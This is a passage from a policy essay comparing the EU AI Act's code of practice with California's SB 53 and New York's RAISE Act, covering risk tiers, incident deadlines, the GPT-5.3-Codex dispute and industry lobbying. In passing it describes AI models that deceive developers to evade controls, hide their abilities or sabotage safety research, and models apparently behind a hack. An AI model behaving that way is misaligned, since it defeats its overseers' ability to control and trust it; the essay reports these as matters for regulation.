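3. The model carries out a complete attack on critical infrastructure by itself.

The code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The developer can't replace the tiers with a looser criterion for cyber offence or the other three compulsory risks. It decides where each tier begins, which safeguards make a tier acceptable and how much risk may remain with those safeguards in place, and it must justify these decisions in the framework.

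The developer must also add a safety margin. The code lists what the margin should allow for, including tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability, improvements after the test and safeguards that attackers get around. It does not set the size of the margin, so two margins could both be "appropriate" and still lead to different outcomes from the same test result. Suppose the developer places the start of the second tier at 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the model completes 42%. A margin of 5 percentage points would keep the model in the first tier, but a margin of 10 points would put it in the second, and the developer would need stronger safeguards before release.

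If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has added safeguards, repeated the assessment, and found the remaining risk acceptable. It might filter requests for attack code, train the model to refuse them, or at first give access only to vetted security professionals. If necessary, it must keep the model off the market or withdraw it.

These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once people can download the model's parameters, they can run it without the filter, and the developer can't recall their copies. The Act's partial exemption for open-source models doesn't apply to those with systemic risk, so a developer planning such a release faces the same duties. It must also consider how it will release the model when judging whether its safeguards are robust enough.

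Models that are no more dangerous than one already assessed face fewer requirements. A developer can treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks and the developer foresees no materially different scenario. The developer can then skip the outside tests and need not publish a summary report. This reduces the effect of the compute threshold on less capable models that exceed it.

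The weak point is the choice of reference model. A developer can choose any model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable. Such a model never had to go through the code's assessment. In effect, Samwald and colleagues took the existing risks as a baseline, which is practical, but nobody had measured them.

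### What the AI Office receives

By the time of release, the developer must give the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what conditions would change that judgment. For the hacking tests, the report must include all relevant results, describe how the testers set up and scored the tasks, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. The developer may black out passages only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit most of the report up to 15 business days after release, but it must still give its reasons for proceeding by the time of release.

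The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see what the model did. Five samples are enough to understand a test, but rarely enough to check it. If one transcript in ten contains a serious scoring mistake, five random samples will include one of those transcripts only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while thirty would include one about 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so five works best as a starting point.

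Developers must update the report when something undermines their reasoning, such as a new tool that makes the model better at hacking or a near miss with a similar model. They must generally update it every six months for their most capable models, even without such an event. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

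Independent evaluators are supposed to keep testing models after release. The code requires the developer to give an adequate number of them free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the code again doesn't specify how many are adequate.

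### When something goes wrong

Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns those words into deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
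| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the reporting period. The developer must provide an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If criminals used the hypothetical model to break into a bank, the developer would have five days to report the chain of events, the harm and its response. It could explain later how the criminals got past the safeguards.

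These deadlines are the firmest numbers in the process, though the code sets no separate deadline for reporting an attack that almost succeeded. They also depend on the developer finding out about the incident. Criminals don't say which model they used, and a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. The code therefore requires developers to look through police reports, news and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems.

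The Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI confirmed in July 2026, raised the question of whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post". A serious breach falls under the five-day deadline, and the code covers incidents throughout a model's life, including development. However, the Act excludes models used for research and development before release from its definition of a general-purpose model, and its definitions prevail over the code's. The developer of an unreleased model could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. This gap is serious because a model can do damage during testing, before the public has heard of it.

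### What a signature is worth

Signing the code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and the EU's legislators confirmed this in the summer of 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

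In a dispute over the hypothetical model's hacking tests, the developer could therefore cite its adherence as evidence, but the Commission could disagree without first rebutting a presumption of compliance.

The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying a law, and so give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the deletion. The legislators reasoned that a code with so little legal effect hardly needed formal approval. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, but according to the recital, developers can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

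The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have assessed the code as adequate. Under the current *Article 56*, the Commission can still write binding common rules for models, but now only if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. So for now the code can't become compulsory through this part of the Act.

A developer that signs the code gets a simpler way to show compliance and a seat on the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs this group, which works on applying the code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The seat may matter a good deal while so many requirements depend on how the word "appropriate" is interpreted.

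The European Commission expects a developer that doesn't sign the code to report how it will otherwise comply with the Act. The developer must still notify the Commission of its model and report serious incidents, because the Act requires both. The two-day and five-day deadlines, the written framework and the compulsory outside testers come from the code, so a non-signatory can propose alternatives.

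How much freedom a developer gains by not signing the code depends on which alternatives the Commission accepts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggests it may serve as a minimum standard of practice. If the AI Office treats it as one, developers that haven't signed will have to explain every large departure from the code.

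### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, 26 companies were among the first to sign, as reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories:

- **Large American technology companies:** Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow.
- **Other well-known model developers:** Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
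- **Smaller or more specialised companies:** AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

Readers can infer little about the safety chapter from the number of signatories, because that chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. For most of the others, signing matters mainly for the transparency and copyright chapters.

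xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It said at the time that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter overreached. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency. For the invented model's hacking tests, xAI would be in the same position as Google or OpenAI.

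Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the code includes risk tiers, a separate risk officer and a 30-day limit on delaying outsiders' findings, none of which Article 55 mentions. But a duty to "assess and mitigate" risk means little until somebody says what assessing involves, and Meta can still propose its own answer. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to understand, because a company that doesn't sign has less guidance on what the Commission will accept.

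DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either. Their absence doesn't mean they refused to sign, and the Act applies to any model they place on the EU market. If such a model poses systemic risk, the AI Office will have to judge the developer's methods without a signed code to check them against.

### Whether a duty without a pass mark can bind

The obvious objection is that a developer with this much discretion can always reach the answer it wants. It writes the scenarios, describes the attacker, picks the tasks, draws the tiers and sets the margin. If the invented model completes 42% of the hacking tasks, a developer keen to release it can start the second tier at 60%. The AI Office might think this reckless, but it would struggle to prove that 60% was wrong, because nobody can say what score makes a serious attack likely. It would also struggle to justify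 a large fine for a margin that was not "appropriate" when no rule specified an appropriate margin.

The reply is that many failures are visible without any agreed measure of danger. The AI Office could establish each of the following from the developer's documents and a look at the product:

- The framework has no tiers for cyberattacks.
- The product can run code and browse the internet, but the testers gave the model neither ability.
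- The developer moved the second tier from 50% to 60% after seeing the result, and the record of changes gives no reason.
- The model reached the second tier, and the developer released it without the safeguards its own framework requires there.
- The report calls the risk acceptable but doesn't explain why.

The code makes such checks easier than they would be under Article 55 alone. The developer has to commit to tiers and safeguards in advance, list and explain every later change, and record at least once a year where it departed from its own framework. It can still choose a lenient limit, but it can't easily switch to one unnoticed after a bad result.

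The reply works better against signatories than against others. A developer that never promised to use tiers doesn't commit a breach just by lacking them, so the AI Office has to argue that the developer's alternative falls short of Article 55. Even a signatory doesn't break the Act merely by departing from a voluntary code, so the AI Office still has to connect the missing step to one of the four legal duties. That should be easy if the developer never ran a test, but harder if a committee met too rarely.

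The reply doesn't cover a developer that does everything on time, explains every choice and sets its limits too high. Its documents would be complete and consistent, but its model could still be dangerous. Two requirements in the code could be used against such a developer. It must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, not just describe them, and its methods must be at least "state of the art", so the AI Office can compare them with what other developers do. A developer that puts its second tier at 60% would have to explain why if the rest of the industry puts it at about 50%, but the comparison doesn't help if the whole industry is at 60%.

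## Holding developers to their own safety policies

California has dealt with the missing standards by making developers' own safety policies binding. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, each of the largest developers must write, publish and follow a policy for catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers already published such policies as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

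Developers choose their own rules and then have to follow them, as Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, explained to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The law can therefore be only as strict as the developers' policies, unless something else makes those policies stricter.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Later rounds of training count towards the total. The law would not cover the hypothetical model in the European example, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens and would need about 42 trillion to reach the Californian threshold.

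Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally powerful model but little revenue doesn't need a safety framework, but it must still publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

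A risk is catastrophic, under the statute, if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
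- evade the control of its developer or user.

Harmful manipulation, which the European code requires developers to assess, is not on the list.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, its response to incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. The word "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. The statute sets no threshold for danger itself, and a developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

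Earlier in the same sentence, SB 53 has stricter wording, which requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. A company must therefore carry out its plan, which the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals does not require.

A developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

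When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

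Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the theft of a model or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and it covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no one is harmed, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

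The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 exposed the limits of that definition. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. An authority might have tried to use the deception category, but it would have had to show both deception and an increase in catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The company's proposed trigger was also fairly narrow, covering conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

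Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its safety policy, but some employees can. SB 53 protects staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

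Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. For the smallest company that the statute counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $15 million for the same company, and the gap widens as the company grows. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so five releases without a required assessment might be one violation or five.

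### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computation and revenue thresholds (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026) and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It differs mostly in how developers are supervised.

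| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration with the state | None | Large developers, by 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Public access to incident reports | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |
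| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York has begun to build an office to hold developers to their safety policies. It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. The penalties in the table come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Registration is a small advance on California, which has no list of the companies that SB 53 covers.

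The laws also share some weaknesses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how they treat models that a company uses only internally. Both laws address such use, but neither defines when it becomes "extensive". Under both, the state receives summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them.

Illinois has passed SB 315, a third law of this type, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach these laws share, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

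### Washington's attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, meaning where Congress has displaced state rules on the subject. Congress had not done this by mid-November 2026, so the California law remains in force and New York's is due to take effect in January.

President Trump warned the states against regulating AI late in 2025, but the warning could not repeal state laws. Six months later, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were legislating more. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

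OpenAI proposed a different route in the same week. Its blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* analyses, would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law, an approach the company called "reverse federalism". The plan would spare developers from following several versions of the same duty and make publishing a safety policy and following it the national model.

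A Senate draft that surfaced in September went further than any of the state laws. It would override state rules, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But News From The States saw little prospect of action before the November elections (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026), and a comprehensive bill was still before Congress on 16 November despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

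A duty of care would still require a standard for judging developers' conduct. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care usually look at what comparable companies do, so they would consider industry practice as evidence.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous abilities. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report for the release, says the rating was a precaution because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold.

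The framework required several safeguards for models rated High, including measures against misalignment during large-scale internal use. These measures were meant to catch any model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those measures and so had broken a policy that California law now required it to follow.

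OpenAI rejected that reading of the clause. It argued that it needed the extra measures only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.

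The legal question is whether the framework already contained the condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. If he is right, OpenAI changed its rule in the safety report for the model the rule applied to. SB 53 would allow that change, but if it was material, OpenAI would have had to publish an amended framework with reasons, not only a sentence in a system card.

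The factual question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the trait. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair reason for doubt, but a high rank on a benchmark doesn't establish that a model passes a threshold nobody has defined. So even a law that only requires a company to keep its own commitments can be hard to enforce when a commitment depends on a measurement that doesn't exist.

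Even if OpenAI misread its framework in good faith, it could still have violated SB 53, though the penalty might be smaller. The law excuses a false or misleading statement that was made honestly and reasonably, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it would enforce the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Apparently, no authority had taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026.

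### What followed in California

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, which depends less on an ambiguous word. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the new legal requirements. According to Forlini, the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

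OpenAI did publish assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, and told Forlini it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its work and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. That reply may be adequate for hacking, for which OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its highest level, but it is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

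If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears not to have followed its framework. If it assigned them privately, the question becomes whether its transparency reports contained the summaries that SB 53 requires. An official could investigate either possibility without deciding how dangerous Astra is. (The argument is weaker for harmful manipulation, because SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks.)

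The Hugging Face hack led to another dispute about wording. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several specialists thought the models behind the hack had reached that level. But the definition of Critical referred to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston believed the models qualified but conceded that the flaws they used might not meet that definition. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

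This time the state acted. In September the Attorney General's office was formally investigating the hack, and at the end of the month it served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The company responded that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

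The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to alleging a breach of SB 53's central duty. But its title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Unfair competition law can cover breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still matter in the case. The older laws also let the state challenge conduct during testing, and public assurances it considers misleading, without having to show a "critical safety incident".

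They are also open to more plaintiffs. In the same month, four advocacy groups used unfair competition law to seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups could not have sued for penalties under SB 53.

### When industry practice is the yardstick

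A law that requires each company to follow its own safety policy does not ensure that the policy is good. The term "state of the art" is supposed to provide a standard to compare it against. The AI Act and the European code use that term, while SB 53 uses a weaker version, which requires developers to describe how they approach "industry-consensus best practices".

The best practice and the consensus can be far apart. Suppose five developers give outside testers two, two, four, four and eight weeks with a new model. The best practice is eight weeks, but the median is four. If the eight-week developer cuts its period to four, the best practice halves and the median does not change. Because a consensus moves only when several companies do, a benchmark based on the leader rises faster, but one company's retreat can lower that benchmark.

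Safety policies show how the benchmark can rise. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and other developers wrote their own. Two years after Anthropic's first version, California's legislators cited such policies as established practice and made them compulsory, even for companies that had never volunteered.

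Precautionary ratings may be becoming an expected practice in a similar way. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. If the AI Office came to regard this approach as state of the art, a developer that waited for proof of danger would have to justify waiting. Officials could ask for that justification without knowing the true risk. But two companies' choices do not yet make an established method, and neither the Act nor the code specifies how many companies would have to adopt it.

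If developers are held to their own safety policies, the standard can fall when a competitor takes fewer precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's October 2024 policy left open a similar option because the company reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

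These conditions slow the weakening of safeguards but don't stop it. If the least careful developer drops its safeguards, a second can reduce its own to just above that level, and a third can then cite the second to justify reducing its own. An authority that compares the companies afterwards will find that weaker safeguards have become common practice. SB 53 does not obviously prevent this, because a developer that invokes an exit clause in its framework is still following the framework.

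Companies can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, of February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause alone while competitors continue. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. That may well be true, and it is also why voluntary promises make a fragile benchmark. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its rules too, because of the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI expects to keep updating its newer framework as models, evaluations and legal requirements change.

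### The reward for vague promises

Holding developers to their own safety policies can give them a reason to write vaguer ones. Suppose one developer promises to run 500 hacking tasks before every release and to add specified safeguards if the model completes half of them, while another promises to assess cyber risk "using appropriate methods". If both run only 300 tasks, the first has broken its policy, but the second has probably kept to its own.

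The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits this worry. OpenAI's cautious High rating made the disputed safeguards an issue, and OpenAI then used the ambiguity of its policy as part of its defence. A company that rated the model lower, or had a looser policy, would have given the Midas Project fewer grounds for complaint. Johnston himself called the law's floor low, since a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not break it.

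The $1 million cap weakens this incentive, at least for a company with billions in revenue. Lawsuits over misleading assurances are a bigger threat, and they also encourage developers to say little. Developers can also keep ambitious promises out of the document that binds them. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, separate from its voluntary policy, and OpenAI has had two documents since May. Keeping the documents separate lets a company set itself a demanding goal without making every missed target an offence, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promises are binding.

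The most direct remedy is for the law to list the subjects a safety policy must cover, so that a developer can't avoid one by leaving it out. SB 53 lists ten items but lets developers decide how precise to be, and Kwon and Casper count self-chosen thresholds among the gaps that let companies define their own obligations. The European code is stricter, requiring its signatories to set measurable risk tiers and specify the safeguards for them in advance. This may be why OpenAI's May 2026 framework has tiers. SB 53 was already in force, and a company worried only about being penalized under it for breaking its own commitments would have had reason to leave them out.

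California and New York both require publication of the safety framework, which lets customers, journalists and rival companies notice a weak policy. Publication also lets readers track revisions. METR, for instance, has posted a marked-up version of one developer's safety framework from November 2025. The Midas Project built both of its complaints from published documents alone. European law relies less on the public and more on the AI Office.

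A vague safety policy is more suspicious when other developers' policies are specific. If four developers state the score at which they add safeguards and a fifth writes "as appropriate", an authority can ask the fifth why. The European code's use of the term "state of the art" gives the AI Office a basis for asking. California's Attorney General has a much weaker basis, because the state requires developers only to describe their approach to best practice. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check a company against its own policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice, which would catch a company that faithfully follows a poor policy. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

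Legislators could also require ambiguous safety frameworks to be interpreted against the developers that wrote them. Courts often treat ambiguous contracts this way, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for safety frameworks. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have argued that its clause clearly contained the condition about autonomy, but calling the clause ambiguous would not have helped it.

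## Who wrote the interim rules, and whether industry captured them

When a law judges developers partly by industry practice, it matters who writes that practice into the rules. Independent experts drafted the European code, but the developers it covers had separate meetings with them and could refuse to sign it. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had used this position to get a much weaker code. But some of those companies thought the code was far too strict, and at least one legal scholar thought the drafters had gone beyond the law.

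### Influence and capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses its influence to steer rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it similarly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule, from weak capture, where companies have diluted a rule that still does some good. They also think people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. To demonstrate it, a critic has to say what the public interest was and show that the rule moved away from it, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

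Companies can also influence policy without changing the text of a rule. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, and nine named information management. These are opinions about American policy, so they aren't evidence about EU policy, but they are a reason to ask who supplied the facts as well as who wanted which wording.

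Influence can also be legitimate. Suppose the drafters of a rule want developers to publish every prompt that got past a safeguard, and a developer points out that criminals could reuse the prompts. If the drafters then drop the idea, a company has changed the rule in its own favour and the public is probably safer. Four tests help to separate such a case from capture:

- Companies had access to the drafters that others lacked.
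- The text changed in the way companies had asked, after they asked.
- The change left the public with less protection than the law was meant to give.
- Nothing else explains the change better, such as a sound technical argument, a limit in the law or pressure from a government.

Passing the first two tests is enough to show influence. Capture requires the other two as well, and they are much harder to establish.

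### Thirteen experts and three drafts

In September 2024, the Commission appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says in its opening statement that the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests.

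Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals asked to take part. The chairs received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The three drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the finished code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

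The code's second draft had 19 commitments for developers of the most capable models, the third had 16, and the final safety chapter has ten. The number of commitments is a poor measure of how strict the code is, because the chairs were also merging and simplifying them.

In the third draft, the chairs also removed all the key performance indicators, which were meant to show whether a developer had carried out each measure. The second draft had contained some preliminary ones, a few with numbers. The chairs told participants not to expect any in the final code and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, had called the second draft "overly prescriptive", so the change suited at least some of industry. But numerical indicators would also have been hard to defend given the state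 of testing, and the published drafts don't show which reason weighed more.

### What developers could do that others could not

Developers met the chairs in separate workshops. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations attended working groups and crowded plenary meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through an app where other participants could vote for the questions they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could react with emojis but not comment or unmute themselves.

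Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, although organisers had promised to share them. Civil-society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since roughly thirty companies were invited to the workshops and the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. But a company that can answer a chair's question in a small meeting has a better chance of shaping a clause than an organisation competing with hundreds of others to ask one of ten questions.

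Separate workshops were defensible because the chairs needed to know what developers could do, and only developers could tell them. The Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all, and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The missing minutes are harder to justify, because some of the other participants could have challenged a company's claims about the cost or feasibility of a test if they had known about them.

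The inequality apparently grew towards the end. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) says that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at a think tank. Their account is plausible, but it doesn't name the companies or cite documents from the meetings.

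The Commission's contractors also had ties to developers. It had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help the AI Office run the process. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award while it worked on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which advertised itself as a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying members included all the largest technology companies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

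The contractors organised meetings, collected questions and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. They didn't write the code, but any summaries they wrote could have left things out. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

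### External evaluation, the list of risks and public disclosure

Unequal access matters most if it changed the text. Companies did not get the same result on every provision.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | A commitment to external risk assessment | External assessment before release | Independent external testers, with exceptions |
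| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list of systemic risks | Moved to the optional list | Not one of the four compulsory risks, though developers must consider threats to fundamental rights |
| Public disclosure | A separate commitment to public transparency | Much reduced, according to civil-society critics | Summaries only, and only where needed to assess or reduce risk |

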